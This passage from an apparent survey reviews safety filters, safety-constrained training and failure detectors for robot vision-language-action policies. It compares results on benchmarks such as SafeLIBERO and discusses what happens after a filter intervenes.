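Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a system, called AEGIS, which fits between an existing VLA policy and the arm without any retraining. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate" and a wine bottle stands in the way. The system works as follows:

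1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the hazard: "wine bottle".
2. An open-vocabulary detector, a network that can search an image for any object described in words, draws a box around the bottle in each camera view.
3. Depth images, which record a distance for every pixel, turn the contents of the boxes into points in space. The software discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest.
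4. A second ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper.
5. Twenty times a second, a quadratic program finds the command closest to the policy's own that keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

Later systems add a tracker, which moves the hazard's ellipsoid when the hazard moves.

AEGIS lets the gap h shrink by at most 10h per second, so it doesn't change an approach at 0.2 m/s until the gap is 2 cm. With a check every 50 milliseconds, the gap can shrink by at most half between checks, so the gripper never reaches a stationary bottle if every measurement is right.

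The quadratic program takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the policy's own computing time. Perception is much slower. In laptop tests, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) reports about 1.15 seconds to name the hazard and 0.46 seconds to detect it in two views. AEGIS therefore performs the first three steps only once, at the start of each run.

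### AEGIS and its benchmark

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated tabletop scenes, each with an obstacle. At Level I the obstacle is close to the object the robot must pick up, and at Level II it is in the arm's path. A collision does not end the run, so a robot can hit the obstacle and still complete the task.

The main policy in their tests was π0.5, a VLA policy from Physical Intelligence. On its own, it avoided collisions in 17.1 percent of runs and completed the task in 57.8 percent. With AEGIS, it avoided collisions in 68.9 percent and completed the task in 67.5 percent. (The project page gives 77.85 and 68.13 percent, but those figures come from a simpler test in which the gripper could not rotate.) The filter could raise task success because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the object it needed. On the longest tasks,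 however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. Hu and colleagues also tried the filter on a real arm but present those results as a video rather than success rates.

A filter that intervenes only in the last few centimetres may have to make a large correction. English and colleagues correct the motion earlier, while the policy is still generating it. The policy, π0.5, starts with random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a chunk of ten actions. After each round, their method predicts where those actions would take the gripper and makes the smallest change that avoids a collision. The next round adapts the rest of the chunk to that change.

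With the gripper unable to rotate, this method avoided collisions in 82.8 percent of runs and completed 81.6 percent of tasks. The AEGIS figures used for comparison, 77.9 and 68.1 percent, match those that Hu and colleagues published for their camera-based system. The comparison therefore favours the newer method, which had the obstacles' true positions. That advantage could explain the small difference in collision avoidance. It seems less likely to explain, on its own, the much larger gain on the longest tasks, where success rose from 43.75 to 76.75 percent.

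### Reading the target from the policy's attention

Naming the hazard only once causes problems when objects move or the robot's target changes. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the naming step with a filter that works out which object the policy is trying to reach and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle.

The filter can get the target's location from the policy's internal attention weights. VLA policies are built on transformers, which contain many components called attention heads. Each head computes weights that determine how much each patch of the image contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Park and colleagues scored every head of π0.5 in four runs, found a few that put most of their weight on the object the arm was heading for, and chose the best one.

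For each object, the filter adds up that head's weights inside the object's outline over several recent frames. It divides the total by the outline's area so that large objects do not score higher merely because of their size. The filter treats the object with the highest score as the target. If the two highest scores are too close, it treats everything as an obstacle, which is cautious but can prevent the robot from grasping anything.

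This gives the filter a simple form of operating context. For example, a plate is an obstacle while the arm reaches for a bowl and becomes the destination once the gripper holds the bowl. Reading the weights takes 0.8 milliseconds because the policy has already done most of the calculation.

Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared their attention-guided filter with a fixed filter that received the obstacle's true outline at the start and never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 76.3 percent of these runs with no filter, 70.8 percent with the fixed filter, and 26.9 percent with the attention-guided filter. With stationary obstacles, the attention-guided filter did slightly worse than the fixed filter, which had perfect information about the obstacle.

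The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just inside the 50 available, on a workstation with two large graphics cards. The policy itself takes about 30 milliseconds per step on average, so the two must run in parallel to stay within the limit.

A more basic weakness is that the filter is no longer independent of the policy. If π0.5 mistakes a knife for the spoon it was told to fetch, it will probably attend to the knife, and the filter will then remove the knife from the list of obstacles. Park and colleagues also found that runs that later failed had less attention on the correct target early on, so the filter may be least reliable when the policy is doing badly.

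### Guarding more of the arm

Both AEGIS and the attention-guided filter protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass while the gripper passes safely above it. Agarwal and Raghunathan extended AEGIS to five ellipsoids, one each for the gripper and wrist and three along the forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the quadratic program, which still takes about 2 milliseconds to solve on a laptop. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected.

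The filter also follows the hazard. It tracks a grid of pixels on the object from one image to the next and shifts the ellipsoid's centre to match every quarter of a second. Each update takes about 3 milliseconds. The method assumes that the object stays at the same height and does not rotate much.

In the main test, hazards stood still or moved at 5 cm/s in one of five patterns, with 624 runs of each. The collision rate was 65.6 percent without a filter, 35.7 percent with AEGIS, and 27.3 percent with this filter. With this filter, 50.4 percent of runs succeeded without a collision, compared with 44.9 percent for AEGIS, but this second difference was not statistically significant.

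The benchmark counts a collision whenever the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre in total, which can happen without the robot touching it. When only runs with actual contact count, the collision rate was 53.9 percent without a filter and 13.2 percent with the new one.

Separate experiments measured the benefit of each addition. Guarding the wrist and forearm reduced the collision rate with stationary hazards from 31.3 to 25.2 percent. When the hazard moved 30 cm, tracking reduced the collision rate from about 30 to 22 percent. Rerunning the detector at regular intervals did not help, because the software rejected any new position more than 5 cm from the last accepted position. It accepted an update in only 184 of 624 runs.

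Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested a small real arm on four tasks while a person moved the hazard by hand. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

### Results with and without a filter

The table gives simulation results for π0.5 with and without each filter. The AEGIS figures come from Agarwal and Raghunathan's rerun, which used a different model to name hazards. The rerun's collision rate is close to the one Hu and colleagues reported. The two tests with moving hazards differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the filters.

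| Filter and hazards | Runs with a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, stationary | 83.4% → 30.8% | 60.0% → 64.9% | 15.1% → 49.8% |
| Attention-guided, stationary | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% | 15.8% → 56.8% |
| Attention-guided, moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| Multi-link, stationary | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% | 15.1% → 51.7% |
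| Multi-link, moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |

Every filter prevents most collisions, and average task success barely falls. But about a quarter of runs still end in a collision, which would be unacceptable for a knife near a hand. In some runs, the robot avoids a collision but doesn't finish the task. Agarwal and Raghunathan found that the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent when they guarded all five parts of the arm against stationary hazards.

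### What the guarantee covers

These collision rates do not contradict the mathematics of barrier functions, because the proof concerns ellipsoids in a model. According to Agarwal and Raghunathan, it shows that the guarded ellipsoids stay clear of the hazard's ellipsoid if all of the following hold:

- the hazard does not move
- the system has the exact position and shape of everything involved
- the arm starts in a safe state
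- the filter acts continuously, and the arm moves as the model predicts
- the quadratic program always has a solution

Their real system relaxes each of these assumptions except the safe start, and they treat its results as empirical. When the program has no solution, no safe correction exists, and their software executes the policy's original command without protection. Park and colleagues use an emergency stop instead. They also simplify the condition for keeping two ellipsoids apart, and describe their margin as practical rather than as a formal certificate.

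Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception errors and unguarded parts of the arm, not to the control logic. Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards suggest that there are other causes too. With only the gripper guarded, 31.3 percent of runs had a collision. Exact hazard geometry reduced this to 21.9 percent, and guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced it to 14.4 percent. Plausible causes of the rest are the unguarded elbow, hazards that shift without contact, errors in the predicted motion of the arm, and programs with no solution.

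None of the three filters has an ellipsoid for the object in the gripper. If the kitchen arm holds a knife whose blade extends beyond the gripper's ellipsoid, the blade can touch someone while h is still positive. The filters also apply the same kind of boundary to every obstacle, whereas the semantic filter Brunke and colleagues built in 2024 changed the boundary based on what the robot was carrying.

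People are harder to protect than the objects in these tests because they can move much faster. A hazard moving at 5 cm/s travels 1.25 cm between two updates of the multi-link tracker. A hand moving at 2 m/s, the speed Thumm and Althoff allowed for, travels 50 cm in the same interval.

### A hazard with the wrong name

Suppose the vision-language model names a milk carton at the far end of the table as the hazard in the scene with the bowl and the wine bottle. The name is plausible, and the detector finds the carton easily. The depth images give it an accurate ellipsoid, and the tracker follows it correctly.

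The gripper then moves towards the bottle, while the carton stays 30 cm away. At that distance, the filter lets the gripper approach the carton at up to 3 m/s, so it does not change the policy's commands. The quadratic program has a solution at every step, and h never approaches zero. The arm knocks over the bottle, but the filter's log shows a safe run. Because the system identifies the hazard only at the start, the bottle remains unprotected for the whole run, which can last 15 seconds.

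Agarwal and Raghunathan observed this kind of failure in 6 of 624 runs. In all six, the same wrong phrase led the filter to guard the wrong object. The overall collision rate did not reveal the problem, since it was 22.4 percent whether the system used the model's names or corrected ones. Although rare, the error was systematic, so a robot that misnames an object in one kitchen may do so every day.

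Better tracking cannot fix this, because the tracker keeps following the wrong object. Treating everything except the target as an obstacle would protect the bottle if the segmentation network recognises it, but the system could then choose the wrong target. A slower model could repeat the naming step in the background, and the filter could guard both objects whenever two answers differ.

### Training safety into the policy

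Developers can instead train the policy to avoid hazards, in which case the robot needs no hazard ellipsoid while it works. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, deliberately provoke unsafe behaviour in simulation and then use reinforcement learning to reduce it. The policy must maximise its expected task reward subject to a limit on its expected safety cost:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

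During training, a penalty on unsafe behaviour grows when the average cost exceeds the limit d and shrinks when the average falls below it. The constraint applies only to the average, so any particular run can still be unsafe. If each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that collides once in every hundred runs satisfies the constraint.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared SafeVLA with ordinary training on five simulated tasks. SafeVLA reduced the safety cost by 34 to 94 percent, but only 22 to 59 percent of its runs succeeded without a violation. Changing the scene's colours raised SafeVLA's average safety cost on one fetching task from 8.98 to 15.1.

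The paper's own method, ShieldVLA, learns a safety value function during training. Where the function indicates that the robot can stay safe, the policy learns only from the task reward. Elsewhere it learns only to get back to safety. This reduced the average cost further on all five tasks and raised safe success to between 32 and 68 percent. No filter checks the policy's actions when it runs.

More training data does not solve the problem either. The benchmark paper *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that more varied demonstrations made policies safer, but the policies still chose poor paths and misunderstood some instructions.

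*SafeDojo* (2026) directly compares a filter with safety training. It fine-tunes OpenVLA on collision-free demonstrations, then either adds AEGIS or trains the policy further, using SafeVLA's method or its own. In the paper's own method, the policy practises inside a network that predicts future video frames, so practice cannot damage anything. The table gives average results on SafeLIBERO Level I.

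| Method | Runs without a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free demonstrations only | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| The same policy with AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| Further training with SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| Further training with SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions but completed the fewest tasks. It reduced the share of runs that succeeded safely by about a quarter, whereas with π0.5 it had more than tripled that share. This policy already avoided many collisions, so the filter had fewer to prevent, and the policy may have performed poorly after the filter corrected its actions. The SafeDojo team was also running a competing method, so AEGIS might have done better with different settings.

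There are still good reasons to use both training and a filter. Training can reduce the number of corrections the filter has to make, and it can teach the policy to keep the robot's elbow clear of obstacles that the filter ignores. A filter can enforce a limit on a newly named hazard immediately, without retraining. SafeDojo recommends adding runtime monitoring and human oversight to its method.

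The second row of the table reports a test of a simple combination, a filter added to a policy trained on safe demonstrations. Whether that combination is worthwhile depends on how much harm a collision would do. Losing 20 percentage points of task success to prevent some bumps is not worthwhile for a robot moving plastic bowls. For an arm holding a knife beside a person, a cut is far worse than an unfinished task, so reducing the collision rate from 36.1 to 18.5 percent would justify the loss, although 18.5 percent is still far too high.

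## What can be monitored when the hazard is not a matter of geometry?

A geometric filter can stop the kitchen arm from hitting an open bag of rice, but once the arm lifts the bag, the rice could spill. That risk depends on how full the bag is, where the gripper holds it and how fast the arm moves, so it can't be measured by the distance between two objects. Nor can keeping the gripper at a distance prevent tearing, because it has to touch cloth or tissue to handle it.

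People can easily recognise a spill or a tear in a picture, so they can label examples for a network to learn from. Latent safety filters use such labels to predict failures and steer the robot away from them. Failure detectors raise an alarm when a run starts to look like a failing one, but they don't steer the robot. Many need no examples of failure.

### Learning to foresee a spill

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a latent safety filter from three learned parts:

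1. A world model turns camera images into a latent state z and predicts the next latent state, z′, for any proposed action.
2. A failure classifier, trained on labelled images, gives a number ℓ(z) that is positive for safe scenes and negative for failures.
3. A safety value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid a failure.

The classifier alone would react too late, because ℓ becomes negative only when the rice is already on the table. The value function looks ahead. It has the same form as the discounted one for explicit states, but ℓ replaces the measured margin and the world model replaces the equations of motion:

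V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)] }

If the world model makes more than one prediction, E is the average over them. For example, suppose ℓ is 1 before a spill and −1 after it, and γ is 0.95. One step before an unavoidable spill, V is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9, although the classifier still gives 1. Two steps before, V is about −0.8. The warning is weaker further from the spill, and 14 steps before it, V is slightly positive.

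The switching rule uses the state that the proposed action would lead to:

- If V(z′) > ε, the robot carries out the policy's action.
- Otherwise, it carries out the action of a safety policy, which has learned to keep V as high as possible.

Nakamura and colleagues set ε above zero (0.3 on their real arm) to allow for numerical errors and delays. The fading warning in the example is another reason to do so.

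The value function and the safety policy learn entirely from the world model's predictions, so training them causes no further spills. But the world model can predict spills only if its own training data include some.

### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

The team first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The camera-based filter classified states almost as accurately as a learned filter given the car's true position (F1 of 0.984 against 0.987). Its safety policy prevented a crash from 240 of the 250 starting states in which one was avoidable, compared with 246 for the other filter.

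In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a collision filter would have forbidden the task. In one recorded failure, the value function was negative from step 14, when the blocks began to tip, whereas the classifier's output became negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter based on the value function reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36 to 20 percent and raised safe success from 64 to 80 percent. An alternative filter that estimated the risk of failure was hard to tune. With a strict threshold, a block still toppled in 22 percent of runs, and the arm completed the task in only 8 percent.

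The real-world test used an open bag of Skittles. The team trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm spilled sweets. They also deliberately trained a bad policy by sealing the bag during its demonstrations, so that it learned to lift the bag from the closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were a single sweet. A policy trained on careful demonstrations dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

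The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar but the world model mispredicted how they would move. Each policy had only fifteen runs, and the paper gives no formal guarantee, but the results are good evidence that a filter can prevent a failure nobody has described in equations.

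### A constraint given as a picture

This filter works for one kind of failure and needs a new value function for any other. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, made the constraint an input instead. The user supplies a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets lying in one corner of the table. The filter encodes the picture as z_c and computes how similar the current scene is to it:

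ℓ(z; z_c) = −similarity(z, z_c)

A scene counts as a failure when ℓ is at or below a threshold δ. During training, any recorded image can specify what to avoid, so the value function V(z; z_c) learns to handle many constraints. A small extra network adjusts the latent states before they are compared. Without it, similarity reflected the wrong features, and the filter rated 48 percent of unsafe states as safe in a simulated car test.

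With the extra network, AnySafe performed nearly as well as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Its safety policy avoided the forbidden area from 92.4 percent of the recoverable starting states, compared with 90.8 percent for the fixed filter. However, AnySafe rated 8.2 percent of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1 percent.

Agrawal and colleagues used a real arm that swept chocolates across a table to compare AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for a different forbidden region. When the picture showed chocolates between two of these regions, AnySafe flagged the new region as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did. The method assumes that the picture resembles something in the world model's training data, so it can handle a new region of a familiar table but not necessarily a new kind of accident. Both tests also concerned where things end up, so it is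 unclear how well a picture can define a tear.

### Choosing the threshold

AnySafe sets δ by conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold using examples that the network did not train on. Suppose the designers have 99 examples of failure, each paired with a picture of the same kind of failure, and they allow the filter to miss 5 percent of failures. The filter scores each pair, giving lower scores to images it rates as more similar. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and any scene that scores at or below it counts as a failure. In general, for N examples and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, which here is 0.95 × 100 = 95.

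This works no matter how good the network is. If a new failure comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses the failure only if its score takes one of the last five places, and the chance of that is 5 percent. Small samples limit how strict the threshold can be. With 19 examples, the 5 percent threshold is the largest score, and with fewer, the method cannot set a 5 percent threshold.

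The argument assumes that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The 5 percent figure is therefore not guaranteed for M&M's if the filter was calibrated on Skittles. It also applies to each dangerous action, not to a whole day's work. If a policy proposed 20 dangerous actions and the misses were independent, the filter would have a 64 percent chance of letting at least one through.

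Agrawal and colleagues note that the guarantee covers the similarity measure, which detects failures that are already visible, but the filter acts on the value function, which predicts failures. They apply the same threshold to both and assume that errors in the value function are small. To calibrate the value function directly, they would need to know from which states failure is unavoidable.

Calibrating a failure detector on failed runs limits how often it misses failures. Most detectors are calibrated on successful runs instead, because failures are scarce. This limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit.

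### A constraint given as a sentence

A constraint such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle" is easier to express in words than in a picture. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes such a sentence as input. The vision-language part of π0.5 combines the sentence, the camera images and the joint readings into one latent state, which the value function uses. When the filter rejects an action, it samples alternatives and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

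The team compared this general filter with sets of single-constraint filters in 50 simulated scenes per task. The filters guarded controllers that ignored the constraints.

| Task and measure | No filter | Single-constraint filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Placing a block: task success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping: runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 58% | 72% |
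| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 50% | 64% |

The general filter was better at stacking, where the constraints differ only in the colour they name, and worse at preventing collisions during wiping. Neither approach is ready for use near people, because about half or more of the runs in the first two tasks still ended in a forbidden collision, and the robot almost stopped wiping in the third.

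The filter did respond to the content of the sentence. In a separate block-placing test, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26 percent of runs and an object not mentioned in the sentence in 74 percent. With objects absent from training, collisions with the forbidden object doubled to 52 percent in this test and rose from 38 to 56 percent in the wiping task. With new block colours, the rate of correct ordering stayed at about 82 percent for three blocks but fell from 64 to 44 percent for four.

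All these constraints were geometric, and during training the simulator supplied the distances that defined a failure. Tabbara and colleagues had hoped that a vision-language model could label failures instead, which would let the method cover spills and tears. They tested eleven models on 500 pictures, half of which showed a forbidden object that the robot had disturbed. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4 percent of the failures, though it correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the safe pictures. Another recognised 85.6 percent of the failures but flagged most of the safe pictures too. Until such models improve, people will have to label the failures that a simulator cannot measure.

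### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

A filter can't act on information that its camera doesn't capture. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested a filter on a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025). The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera added, it succeeded every time.

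The usual measure of accuracy largely hid this problem. A simple classifier that used the ordinary images was right 87 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 62.6 percent when the safe and unsafe classes were given equal weight, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Other hazards become visible only when it is too late. In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. The model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger made this mistake once.

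Kim and colleagues found two partial remedies that need only an ordinary camera during operation. They trained the wax model with thermal images so that it learned which visible signs go with heat, and they calibrated the rice filter to intervene at a lower predicted risk. Both changes made the robot safer but more cautious.

Even when the camera captures the hazard, the encoder may discard it, because a world model learns to predict its own latent states, not to preserve what matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must block as a result. If a filter can't distinguish between ten recorded actions, eight safe and two dangerous, it has to block all ten to block the dangerous two. The paper groups similar latent states and actions, then calculates the share of all safe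 actions that fall into groups also containing dangerous ones. It proves that a filter with one decision per group must block at least that share to miss no recorded failure.

Two filters conformally calibrated to the same miss rate can still differ greatly in how many safe actions they refuse. In a navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three designs at the same calibrated miss rate: a safety classifier on top of an existing world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. It can recover information that the world model's encoder discards, provided the camera captured it.

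A latent filter may also confidently rate unfamiliar scenes as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds the world model's uncertainty to the state on which the value function depends. The filter treats very uncertain predictions as failures and steers the robot back towards situations that the model can predict. This helps only when the model's uncertainty rises, and it may not rise if a full bottle looks exactly like an empty one.

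### Alarms from inside the policy

A failure detector reads some signal while the policy runs and raises an alarm when the signal looks wrong, without defining the hazard.

Agia describes Sentinel, a system that checks whether a policy's successive action chunks are consistent. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. A policy may have several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, so Sentinel samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the disagreement over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that about 95 percent of successful runs stay below.

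A steady policy can still fail, for example by stalling, so Sentinel also has a vision-language model review the video and judge whether the robot is making progress. In a test where a real robot pushed a chair, the chunk comparison detected 8 of 10 failures and the vision-language model detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The model needed the video. In a simulated task where it received only a single image, it classified every successful run as a failure.

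*SAFE* (2025) trained a detector that uses a policy's internal features to estimate the likelihood that a run will fail. It trained the detector on successful and failed runs of several VLA policies and tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on this method to make detection more reliable when conditions change after training.

A monitor can also track the policy's attention. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) records how much attention a policy gives to the objects named in the instruction, to other objects and to the gripper. It compares this record with one from a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ too much for three seconds.

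Darwish and colleagues tested four VLA policies in simulation on rephrased instructions. The monitor stopped 87 to 100 percent of failing runs and 3 to 5 percent of successful ones. They also tested other signals with the same stopping rule. Chunk consistency, which they could compute for three of the policies, detected 82 to 93 percent of failures. A detector modelled on *SAFE* caught 73 to 100 percent, but it needed failed runs for training. The policy's own uncertainty was unreliable, detecting 15 to 91 percent. These signals might have done better with their own stopping rules.

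### Alarms from what the camera shows

If the arm moves left, the picture from its wrist camera should shift to match. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of consistency between images and motion to detect faults in the policy's observations or actions. In simulation, they froze the camera image partway through 2,000 runs. The VLA policy alone kept moving and failed in 97 percent of these runs. With ActFovea, the arm stopped in all 2,000, after an average of two more small steps.

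ActFovea is also meant to repair less severe faults. It raised task success from 49.3 to 90.3 percent when a pattern covered part of the image, but the pattern always appeared after a clean start, so the system had an earlier clean image to work from. The gains were smaller for delayed images and drifting actions, and success did not fall in undisturbed runs. Yu and colleagues do not claim that stopping the arm prevents collisions.

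*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a world model trained only on successful demonstrations. Given recent images and the commanded actions, the model predicts the scene four steps later by turning random noise into a plausible latent state. To check the real scene, the detector runs this process backwards. A plausible scene maps back to ordinary noise, while an implausible one maps to extreme values and triggers an alarm.

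The team tested the detector on two simulated tasks and two with a real surgical robot and synthetic tissue. With the wrist camera, it detected 95.6 percent of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.5 percent of 80 successful ones. With the same world model, the more obvious method of predicting one future scene and measuring the error detected only 19.7 percent of failures. Huang and colleagues explain that relying on a single prediction can penalise harmless variation. The detector's performance depended heavily on the view, and detection fell to 46.2 percent with a fixed camera further away.

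Most of the failures were staged, for example by forcing the gripper open. The detector caught 98.7 percent of these, but 87.8 percent of the 90 failures that the policies produced on their own. The lower figure is probably the better guide to real use.

| Detector and test | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agia, real chair task | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s into the run, on average |
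| Darwish and colleagues, four policies | 87–100% | 3–5% | Median of 5–12 s into a 20 s run |
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began, on average |

When a policy rarely fails, many alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. The attention monitor stopped 58 failing and 3 successful runs of OpenVLA, so 5 percent of its stops were mistaken. For π0.5, which failed far less often, it stopped 11 failing and 5 successful runs, so 31 percent were mistaken. As policies improve, a growing share of alarms will be false unless the monitors improve too.

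### Confident failures

These signals are weakest when a policy consistently does the wrong thing. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, Sentinel's chunk comparison detected only 44 percent of them. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 93 percent but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The attention monitor mostly missed runs where the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp it.

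A more serious gap is that these detectors can miss safety violations in successful runs. The SafeVLA-Bench results showed that many successful runs break safety rules, and a detector calibrated on such runs would treat the violations as normal, as would limits measured from demonstrations. If the kitchen arm passes the knife 5 cm from someone's hand every time it finishes a task, its plans are consistent, its attention is on the right object and the video shows steady progress, so none of these detectors would raise an alarm. The arm still needs a stated constraint on the knife, which the detectors can supplement.

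### Alarms that come too late

Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. GPT-4o, the vision-language model used in its tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond. That delay is acceptable when a robot has stalled but not when it is about to cut someone.

The attention monitor cannot stop the robot before five seconds, because it ignores the first two seconds of a run and then requires three seconds of sustained deviation. Its median stopping time for π0.5 was exactly five seconds. Stopping then avoids 15 seconds of useless movement, but a knife moving at half a metre per second would already have travelled 2.5 metres.

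The surgical detector is faster, and its delay varies with the failure. It took 0.07 seconds on average to detect that the gripper had lost hold of tissue, but 3.44 seconds when the needle had started in an unusual place. The overall average was 0.98 seconds, in which an instrument could move almost 5 cm at the 50 mm/s speed limit of the robot that operated on the rabbits. The detector may be fast enough to deal with a dropped needle, but not to prevent a cut.

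Latent safety filters are designed to intervene before a failure, but an early warning is useful only if the robot then responds correctly. With the bag of classic M&M's, the sweets spilled even though the filter began to override the unsafe motion before any fell.

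## What happens after the monitor steps in?

A run can still end badly even when the monitor overrides the policy in time, as happened with the M&M's. After an override, the arm is off the policy's planned path, the task is unfinished, and in most systems the same policy soon regains control.

### Detours that the demonstrations never covered

A policy trained by imitation learns only from the situations its demonstrators encountered. Suppose they always moved the kitchen arm straight from the drawer to the sponge. If a barrier filter pushes the arm 15 cm to the left to avoid a wine bottle, the wrist camera shows the table from an angle that appears in no demonstration. The policy's next action may be poor, which can take the arm even further from familiar situations.

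In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured how a safety filter affected a diffusion policy on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. Without a filter, the policy finished the task in 77 percent of 30 runs, but every run broke the safety constraint. With a barrier filter, it finished only 43 percent. The filter often pushed the arm out of the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble returning it.

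Their own filter, PACS, turns the policy's action chunk into one smooth trajectory and never leaves that planned path. Like Thumm and Althoff's filter, it brakes along the path when a person could otherwise reach the moving arm. The policy's inputs were camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so they did not distinguish a slow arm from a fast one. With PACS, the arm finished 80 percent of runs and never broke the constraint.

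An arm that can only brake can continue once an obstacle moves away, as a person's hand usually does, but it would stay stuck behind a stationary object such as a wine bottle. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied this case by placing an obstacle on the direct route in every run, forcing the arm to go around it. They kept the same barrier filter, modelled on AEGIS, and changed the training. Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary set, all 200 took the direct route. In the varied sets, 150 of the 200 took curved or sideways routes, or went around obstacles.

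The table gives the share of runs that completed the task. In the first two rows the remedy is braking along the path, and in the others it is varied demonstrations.

| Policy and task | No filter | Barrier filter | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, three simulated tasks | 70% | 4% | 69–72% |
| Diffusion policy, real sorting | 77% | 43% | 80% |
| π0.5, real sponge task | 30% | 5% | 65–75% |
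| π0.5, real drawer task | 45% | 5% | 75–90% |
| GR00T N1.5, real sponge task | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, real drawer task | 70% | 40% | 70–90% |

The two studies share some authors, and each real-robot figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs. Still, π0.5 went from 15 successes in 40 runs to 2, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. But GR00T N1.5, another VLA policy, did slightly better with the filter on one task, and when Agarwal and Raghunathan filtered π0.5 around moving hazards in simulation, task success barely changed. A likely reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues' obstacle blocked the way every time, so the filter had to push the arm much further off course.

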